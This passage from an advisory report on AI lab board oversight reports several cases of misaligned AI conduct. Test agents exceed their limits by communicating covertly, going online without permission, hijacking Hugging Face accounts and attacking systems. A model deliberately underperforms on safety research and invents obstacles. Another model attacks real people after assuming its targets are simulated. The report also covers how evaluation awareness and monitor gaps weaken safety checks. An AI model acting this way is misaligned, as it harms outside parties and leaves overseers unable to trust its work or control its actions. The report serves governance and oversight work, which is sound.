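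Major decisions should include public releases, the first internal use of a much more capable model, the start of an unusually large training run, a restart after an incident, and any weakening of the safety framework. Management should send the papers for these decisions at least a week ahead, because directors who receive 200 pages the night before a vote can do little except trust the summary.

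Writing the papers takes time from the staff who run the tests. A written record of near misses can also help people who later sue the lab, so company lawyers may push for bland wording or unrecorded briefings. Another risk is sending directors too much material. Boeing's directors received plenty of reports, and the problem with its inspection stamps still didn't improve. A reasonable compromise would be about ten pages that every director must read, with the evidence in annexes.

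Some evidence suggests that demands for information change decisions. Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had often asked for more data before its final review and that these requests had delayed models. Not For Private Gain describes this as encouraging but notes the lack of public detail on when and why the committee used its powers. It's therefore unclear whether the delays made any model safer.

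### How to read a clean evaluation result

Suppose a lab puts a model through 1,000 trials to see whether it will tamper with a monitor, and it never does. It would be easy to read this as a failure rate of zero, but the result supports something weaker. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that still fits a clean result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

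(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,000 trials, p is about 0.3%. A model that tampers in three of every thousand runs would still show no failures in this test about one time in twenty. If the lab runs that model a million times a day, the model could tamper about 3,000 times a day despite a clean test.

That figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. To be equally confident that the model fails no more than once per million runs, a lab would need about three million trials without a failure. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the upper limit only from 0.3% to about 0.5%, but it proves that the model is capable of the behaviour.

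The director should then ask what a failure would lead to. Three thousand attempts a day to skip a tedious step might be only a nuisance, while a single successful attempt to copy the model outside the lab could be a disaster. Adding an independent monitor that stops 99% of failures would cut the 3,000 to 30. But a model that is trying to avoid the monitor may fail mostly in cases the monitor can't see, so management has to show that the monitor's misses are independent of the model's failures.

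Even the 0.3% limit may be far too low, because it assumes that the trials are independent and that the lab detects every failure. Real tests often break these assumptions. If the lab wrote 50 scenarios and ran each one 20 times, and the model behaves much the same way in every run of a scenario, the test has closer to 50 independent trials than 1,000, and the upper limit is nearly 6%. If the software that grades the transcripts catches only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles.

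A harder problem is that the model may detect that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its behaviour matches its developer's intentions. If the same share held in the example and the model behaved well whenever it considered this, only about 40 of the 1,000 trials would show how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test. With no failures in those 40 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 7%, or more than 70,000 failures a day.

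That is close to a worst case, because a model can consider that it is in a test and still do what it would have done otherwise. Anthropic's own audits, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), come closer to measuring the effect of this awareness. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

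A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which makes the results look too good, or it may behave worse because it decides that nothing around it is real. During an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A director should be sceptical if management drops a failure from the results on the grounds that the model thought it was playing a game.

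When a safety test finds no problems, a director who can't follow the statistics can ask management how many different situations the lab tested, what share of planted failures its graders caught, and how the model behaved in the trials where it showed no sign of suspecting a test. If the lab hasn't measured these, the board should treat the result as weak evidence.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face incident

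OpenAI meant the agents in its tests to work separately and without unrestricted internet access. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of a later account by OpenAI's researchers, agents had begun leaving each other messages on an improvised message board inside the company's network by 12 May 2026. As early as May, agents also hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses. That became public only in mid-September, through Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

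In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. Accounts differ on how poor the team's judgment was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, takes OpenAI's technical report to mean that staff chose not to interfere, stop work or tell anyone more senior. Not For Private Gain writes that nobody grasped the significance at the time. Both could be true, since people rarely escalate something they don't think matters.

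*The New York Times* reported in September that senior executives had received a more general warning months before the agents broke out. Two employees had emailed them to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The report relies on emails that the reporters saw and on the employees' statement that no extra security measures followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces its opening. The warning did not predict this attack, but OpenAI did turn out to need better monitoring.

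On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. Sabin reports that the staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents found another way to communicate within about three days.

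According to Fortune (2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI did not know either. On 19 July agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems, and Mowshowitz says this finally made OpenAI notice. On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

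On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee and with outside advisers. As of early December 2026, there is no public account of what the committee had heard before the attack. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September to disclose how it had kept the committee informed. Later reporting has not answered the question, including *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), which covers the employees' emails and the dispute over OpenAI's firing of safety staff involved in the investigation.

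Outsiders don't know how much the committee knew, so they can't tell which problem OpenAI needs to fix. OpenAI's reporting rules failed if the committee knew nothing. But if it knew about the June alert and let the tests continue, its judgement was at fault, and better reporting would not have helped.

### What the board should hear within a day

Ten weeks passed between the agents' first known messages and OpenAI's public statement, so all of it could have happened between two quarterly meetings. A lab therefore needs a list of events that management must report to directors within 24 hours. Boeing's settlement included a similar rule for serious incidents. Most of the list can come from what happened at OpenAI.

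| Tell the board within a day if... | What would have set it off at OpenAI | Time before the attack of 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents communicate or cooperate in a way that nobody set up | A team sees the message board in late May | About six weeks |
| A model reaches the internet or another system without permission | The same team sees agents online | About six weeks |
| A security alert leads back to the lab's own model, even if staff let it keep running | The alert of 27 June | 12 days |
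| A model's actions crash or damage an internal system | The server crash of 4 July | 5 days |
| Management plans to restart a test or training run after such an event | The restart of 7 July | 2 days |
| An executive overrules a written safety warning to protect the schedule | The reply to the two employees | Possibly months |
| Staff find that a safeguard in the board's papers was not running | The gap in monitoring of the evaluations | Unknown |
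| An outsider reports an attack by an AI agent and the lab can't rule out its own | Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July | A week after it began |

Any lab should add the theft of a model, a test result that crosses a danger threshold, and any event it must report by law. The restart needs a stricter rule than the other events. Directors should hear about it beforehand, along with the evidence that the fix works. OpenAI's first fix appears to have lasted only days.

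The 24 hours should start when anyone on duty connects the event to a model. If management can wait until an investigation confirms the link, the deadline means little. The first notice can be half a page covering what staff have seen, what they don't yet know, whether the model is still running, and who decided to let it run. It should go to the chair of the safety committee and every other director, so that no single person can withhold it.

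The main objection to these rules is the risk of false alarms. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and a lab that runs thousands of agents might trigger some of the rules every week. Directors may stop reading notices that arrive that often. The board could narrow the triggers after a few months, but it should not do so in advance, because directors ought to know if agents escape their limits every week.

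A notice to the board would have made a senior manager consider what one team saw in May alongside what the on-call staff saw on 27 June, and defend the decision to continue. The on-call staff made that decision quickly, perhaps without knowing what the other team had seen. The notice might not have changed the outcome, since those staff understood the systems far better than any director. But OpenAI concluded that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it paused some training after the attack. A pause in late May would have been much easier than one in August, when OpenAI also had to explain a breach at another company.

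### What labs already have to report

Labs already produce much of the material for these papers to meet obligations to others. Version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework, in effect since February 2026, commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains. In some circumstances, an outside reviewer must examine them. These reports are the closest thing any lab publishes to the board paper described here. A director needs the unredacted version, plus the items that a public document is likely to cover in less detail, especially staff dissent and the log of departures.

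California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice add fixed deadlines. The code is voluntary, but labs can use it to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Rule | What the lab must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab notifies |
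| SB 53 | Public transparency report on a new model | Before or at deployment |
| SB 53 | Revised safety framework, with reasons for a material change | Within 30 days of the change |
| SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery |
| SB 53 | Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority | Within 24 hours |
| EU code | Model report to the EU's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, with a short delay possible |
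| EU code | Updated report on the lab's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| EU code | First report of a serious incident | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU code | Follow-up reports | At least every four weeks until resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |

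SB 53 requires quarterly summaries only from large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These summaries are a good basis for the board's quarterly papers because they cover internal use. A director should ask for both the summary and the full assessment behind it. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for staff concerns and to share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a complaint accuses. Directors are therefore already entitled by law to some of the dissent that the board should see.

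The legal definitions are too narrow to serve as triggers for reporting to the board. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the message board in May qualified. No one had been physically harmed, so it would have been easy to conclude that there was no duty to report.

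The EU code counts cyberattacks by a model as serious cybersecurity breaches, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face fits it better. But its five-day deadline starts only when the lab learns that its model was involved. OpenAI did not learn this until days after the attack had ended, and the deadline may start very late for a lab that monitors its models badly. Lawyers could also dispute whether the code applies to a research model that nobody has put on the market. The board's rule applies earlier because it covers unexplained events inside the lab, before anyone outside has been harmed.

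Another reason to ask for everything the lab sends to regulators is that a director can compare it with the board papers for the same period. If the account of internal use sent to California was more worrying or more reassuring than the one the directors received, somebody should explain the difference.

### The right to inspect company records

If management won't supply a document, a director can use the right of access to company records under section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law. If the company still refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery to order access. The company then has to prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas a shareholder normally has to prove that theirs is proper. Checking whether a model is safe is clearly a proper purpose for a director of an AI lab.

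Delaware judges have applied directors' right to information generously, including for investors' representatives. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a director of a hotel company, who had co-founded an investment firm with a large stake in it, complained that his colleagues had withheld information from him about a major deal. The judge ordered the company to hand over documents, including some legal advice. Under the ruling, a board may withhold privileged material from a director who agreed to the limit beforehand, who was left off a committee the board formed openly, or who had clearly become the company's opponent. An investor director should therefore read any information agreement attached to the seat closely, and should object if the board sets up a safety committee whose papers other directors can't see.

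The right covers only existing records, so a director can't use it to make management run a test or write an analysis. Enforcing it in court may take weeks or months, even in a fast case, while a lab can decide on a release in days. A 2025 amendment to section 220 defined "books and records" as a list of mostly formal documents, such as minutes and materials given to the board. Legislators had shareholders in mind, but a company might try to use the definition against a director who wanted raw test results.

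It is therefore better for the director to have the board adopt the schedule of papers by resolution while relations are good. The resolution should state that directors may see the underlying test data and incident logs within two working days of asking, and may question the staff who produced them. If that fails, a precise written request works better than a broad one. For example, a request for "all decisions since 1 May to continue a test after a security alert, with the names of those who made them" is hard to misunderstand, and a refusal would be on record if something later went wrong.

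A director doesn't need dangerous details, such as the steps in a pathogen test, and should ask staff to remove them. The director also shouldn't assume that board information can be shared with their fund, particularly if the fund has invested in a rival lab. At a listed company like Anthropic, news that a model has failed a safety test could move the share price, so a fund that traded on it could break insider-trading law. Before receiving any sensitive papers, the director should agree with the company's lawyers on exactly what the director may tell partners at the fund.

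## How can the director check what management reports?

The board has to oversee the same people who write the lab's risk papers. They choose the tests, interpret the results and decide how worried to sound. Most of them may be honest, but a director can't tell that from the papers, and even honest people tend to judge their own work leniently.

In a video deposition for *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. The article includes no reply from Altman, and Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking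 Machines Lab, so her account needs some caution. In what seems to be the same story in *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's.

Murati worked with these people every day, and a director who meets them a few times a year would be much easier to mislead. But checking only required asking the lawyers. A board can have an internal audit team, outside evaluators or its own advisers ask such questions, and each has different blind spots.

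| Who checks | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Skipped reviews, safeguards that nobody switched on, promised fixes that never happened | Scientific flaws in a test, if the team has no AI specialists |
| Outside evaluators | Weak arguments, optimistic readings of the data, abilities the lab underrated | Anything the lab won't show them, and anything that happens after they leave |
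| The board's own advisers | Gaps and contradictions in the board papers | Facts that never reached the papers |

### Internal audit

Internal audit is a team inside the company that tests its controls and reports to the board, not to management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI labs should have one, as most listed companies do. Schuett uses the Three Lines Model, a standard risk management scheme. At a lab, the first line would be the teams that build and release models, and the second would be the safety and compliance staff who advise and challenge them. Internal audit is the third line, and it takes no part in the work itself, so it can tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

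In a case like the one Murati described, an auditor with no knowledge of AI could list every model released that year and ask for the safety review of each. If a review was missing, the auditor would ask who had approved the exception and then confirm it with that person.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of audit. A model audit examines the model itself, including whether the tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they should. A systems audit examines the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance audit examines who may approve a release and whether anyone can override the rules. Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. They also need AI safety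 specialists, who are scarce. Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work in systems audits, and governance audits use well-established methods.

This suggests that a lab starting from nothing should begin by auditing systems and governance. Several of the failures in 2026 were in these areas, including the monitors that did not run during OpenAI's evaluations and the batch of transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed. But an auditor could confirm that the lab ran every required test without noticing that the tests were bad, so the lab would still need specialists. Gomez and colleagues suggest having a permanent head of audit who brings in outside experts for particular jobs. The head of audit can also control how much sensitive material each expert sees, for example by having them work in a secure room.

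An annual audit would be too slow for much of this. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so three or four could appear between audits. They recommend different frequencies for different risks. A lab might audit its decision rules once a year, check continuously that its monitors are running, and order a quick review when something unusual happens.

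Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit adds friction and that senior managers can capture it. An auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive will hesitate to report that the chief executive skipped a review. The board should therefore appoint the head of audit, set that person's pay, and approve any dismissal. It should also approve the audit plan and meet the head of audit regularly without management present.

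Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies come from ordinary companies, and well-run companies may be more likely to invest in audit. Nobody has shown that internal audit makes an AI lab safer, but it is cheap by a lab's standards. Ten auditors at a generous $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, about 0.01% of what investors paid for shares in Anthropic's flotation. The time other employees spend on the audits would probably cost more than the auditors do.

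A director may be able to start with the lab's internal auditors. Listed companies usually have them to check the accounts, and the director can ask whether their remit also covers the safety framework. The EU code of practice gives the director some grounds for asking, because labs that sign it must make someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

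### What outside evaluators can see and publish

An outside evaluator's opinion isn't worth much if the lab gives the evaluator little information. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews labs' risk reports, has worked with Anthropic under several quite different sets of terms in 2026.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) had less information when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in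 Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A director who hears that "METR reviewed this" should ask to see the terms of the review. The board needs to know what the evaluator saw, what it asked for and did not get, and who could change or block what it wrote.

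Financial independence is also hard to achieve completely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the sensible rule that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR took no payment for its largest assessment of Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all this and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. That may be the hardest pressure to remove. A board could reduce it by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, so that management can't end the arrangement after a bad report.

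Outside evaluators can find a problem and still be unable to tell whether the lab has fixed it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An internal auditor could verify the fixes after the outside evaluators have left.

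### What METR found at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access that it describes as "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received desks and company equipment.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and shows what deep access can reveal. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. They did not try those models themselves or ask to, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests.

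Most of METR's team concluded that, on tasks where a grader can tell whether the model succeeded, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained about 80% of the acceleration.

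The number is uncertain, but it matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI could plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

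Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of progress. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding those methods, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so it would take four to nine times as much labour. She guesses about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner. If the overall rate doubles, about six months of progress at the old pace will happen between the meetings of a board that meets every three months.

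The public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a calmer picture than the private one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

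METR thought the August report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR considered the staff survey the report relied on weak evidence, and found that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

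A director who read only the public August report would have thought the threshold was some way off. The private version would have corrected that. METR added an outside opinion that the company's wording was too reassuring, along with evidence that the faster pace had lasted. Released models alone would have made this hard to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they fit a story in which one model was a big jump and the underlying pace stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models rule that story out, in his view. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

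The public can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. That is a decent reason to keep the details from competitors but not from the board, so a director should ask for METR's unredacted findings. If the director's fund has also invested in a rival lab, management's worry is more reasonable, and another director could read them instead.

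Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had reached no conclusion on the split, and Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping the check. The board can still ask management directly for the figures and have internal audit confirm them.

It is hard to say whether METR's work changed any decision. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. METR's investigation may have hastened this statement. But according to Cotra, the company had already written in an earlier version that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it may have been about to announce this anyway.

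### The auditors due by 31 December

More labs will soon have outside auditors of some kind. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to form internal safety teams (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

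The auditors' role is much less clear. Anthropic says it has pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could mean anything from a full audit of a lab's controls to a few weeks of model tests. Schuett notes that METR, for example, sees itself as a research organisation and not an auditor. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against. As of 5 December, public accounts of the accord do not establish whether auditors will report to boards, to management or to the government.

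The contract with the safety auditor will settle much of what the accord leaves open, which gives a director an opportunity to shape the audit. Under American law, the audit committee of a listed company's board appoints, pays and oversees the firm that audits the accounts. An investor director could propose the same arrangement for the safety auditor before management signs the contract. The contract should cover internal deployment as well as public releases and let the auditor speak to directors without management present. Management could ask for redactions in anything the auditor publishes, but not in the version that goes to the board.

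If a lab has already signed a narrow contract to meet the deadline, the director can ask for a wider one at the first renewal. A short, uncritical report will easily satisfy a voluntary pledge that specifies so little about scope.

### Advisers, and when directors may rely on them

Directors can also hire an expert to help them interpret the evidence. Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence.

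This protection has limits. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a shareholder can overcome it by showing, for instance, that the directors did not rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the same court held that directors could not rely on a chief executive's twenty-minute talk about a merger as a report, because he knew too little about the terms himself. Directors might likewise be unable to rely on an executive's quick oral summary of safety tests that someone else ran.

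The statute covers reports from officers, so a director who trusts management's risk report without checking it will usually be safe in court, unless the director has good reason to doubt it. After METR's review in May, for example, an Anthropic director would have had a harder time claiming good-faith reliance on the February report without asking how management answered the criticism.

An adviser with technical training is useful mainly for reading the papers on the directors' behalf. The adviser could compare two successive risk reports, read the outside evaluators' unredacted findings, and suggest the two or three questions that management would find hardest to answer. This might take a few days each quarter. The adviser should disclose any stock in the lab and any recent job offers from it. Because the field is small, this will rule out some of the best candidates.

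The board or one of its committees should hire the adviser who checks management's reports, at the company's expense, so the director will need colleagues' votes. An investor director should usually not use their own fund's AI analysts for this, even very good ones. The analysts share the fund's interest in a fast release, they may have no right to see board papers, and a court might not accept that the company had selected them.

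### When AI does the safety work

The checks so far mostly concern people who might mislead the board or fool themselves. But labs now give AI models a growing share of safety research, and a model can do the work badly without management knowing.

OpenAI (2026) described such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and some as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. It didn't tell anyone it was underperforming, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

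The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks were uncomfortable, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so this may not be a general trait of AI models. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

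A board could therefore receive an honest report based on poor work. Suppose a model writes a weak test for sabotage, a second model passes it, and a manager truthfully reports the pass. Internal audit would find every record in order. Outside evaluators face some of the same risk, since METR used most of the free model access Anthropic gave it to analyse data. There is no sign that this affected its findings. Evaluators could reduce the risk by repeating important analyses with another company's model or by hand.

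People could also redo a fairly small random sample of the AI's safety work. If one piece in ten is badly done, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad piece, by the same arithmetic as for clean test results. The reviewers still have to recognise bad work, which is hard if the fault is a promising idea that the model quietly dropped. Repeating some tasks with the safety purpose disguised would help, as OpenAI's comparison suggests.

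### Five questions for any risk report

A director without technical training can put these questions to whoever presents the report, and can usually tell whether the answer is specific.

1. **What is worded differently in the private version, and why?** At Anthropic in August, the answer would have revealed that the company thought it might already have passed a factor of two.
2. **How close is each result to the threshold, and how wrong could the estimate be?** "Below the threshold" means very little if the estimate is 1.97, the threshold is 2 and the range runs from 1.5 to 2.8.
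3. **Who outside the team that wrote this has checked the main conclusion, and what did they see?** Management should name the person or organisation and list the evidence. An outsider who saw only the finished report has checked its reasoning but not its facts.
4. **What did anyone ask to check and not get to?** This covers requests that management refused, checks that it dropped and work that ran out of time. If the answer is "nothing", the director can put the same question to the evaluators privately.
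5. **Which parts of this work did AI do, and how much of that did a person redo?** If nobody knows, the board should have people redo a sample before it relies on the conclusion.

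## What should a board safety committee be able to do?

A full board that meets every quarter can't study test data, question outside evaluators, and follow up on every incident. Boards usually give such work to a committee of a few directors, who study the subject closely and either advise the rest of the board or decide for it. Delaware law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee, even one with a single member. It also lets the board decide who sits on a safety committee, what the committee can stop, and who works for it.

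OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee illustrates these choices. Its membership and powers have changed a great deal since 2024, two attorneys general have written those powers into agreements with the company, and its chair has testified about using them.

### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI (2024) announced its safety committee on 28 May 2024. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five of the company's technical leaders, including the chief scientist, were also members. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. It had plenty of expertise, but the people running the company were helping to judge whether the company was careful enough.

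In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the safety committee would become an "independent Board oversight committee". Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Executives would brief them on safety tests before major releases. The committee could now delay a release "along with the full board", but it was unclear whether it could do so if the rest of the board disagreed. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the authority to delay releases as the committee's own.

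The October 2025 agreements went further. When OpenAI wanted to restructure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of not objecting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Without that provision, the committee could check whether management had followed the safety framework but could do nothing about a danger the framework had missed.

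The memorandum also keeps the committee within the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend every meeting of its board and committees.

| | May 2024 | September 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter | Kolter, who may not join the company's board |
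| Chief executive | A member | Not a member | Not a member |
| Power | Recommends measures to the full board | Can delay a release, along with the full board | Can require safety measures, including halting a release, and has an approval right by contract |
| Protection against losing its powers | None known | None known | The nonprofit must warn California's attorney general of any material change |

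O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But they also made those powers harder to remove. A board can dissolve an ordinary committee at its next meeting, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

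A director at another lab probably can't get a state official to protect its safety committee. The director could instead ask for a bylaw that lets the board narrow the committee's remit only with a large majority and after giving every director a written explanation. Anthropic's board could also promise to notify the Long-Term Benefit Trust of any such change.

### Does the committee cover training and internal use?

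The power to halt a release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the agents involved internally. It is less clear whether the committee could have stopped those tests.

The memorandum gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", and development includes training and testing. On that reading, the committee can require the company to pause a test as a safety measure. But company lawyers could reply that "up to and including" makes halting a release the strongest measure available, which would rule out stopping a training run. The first reading seems better, since the text mentions development, but an incident would be a bad time to argue about it. The contract containing the approval right might settle the question, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the relevant wording or explained what it counts as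 "safety and security".

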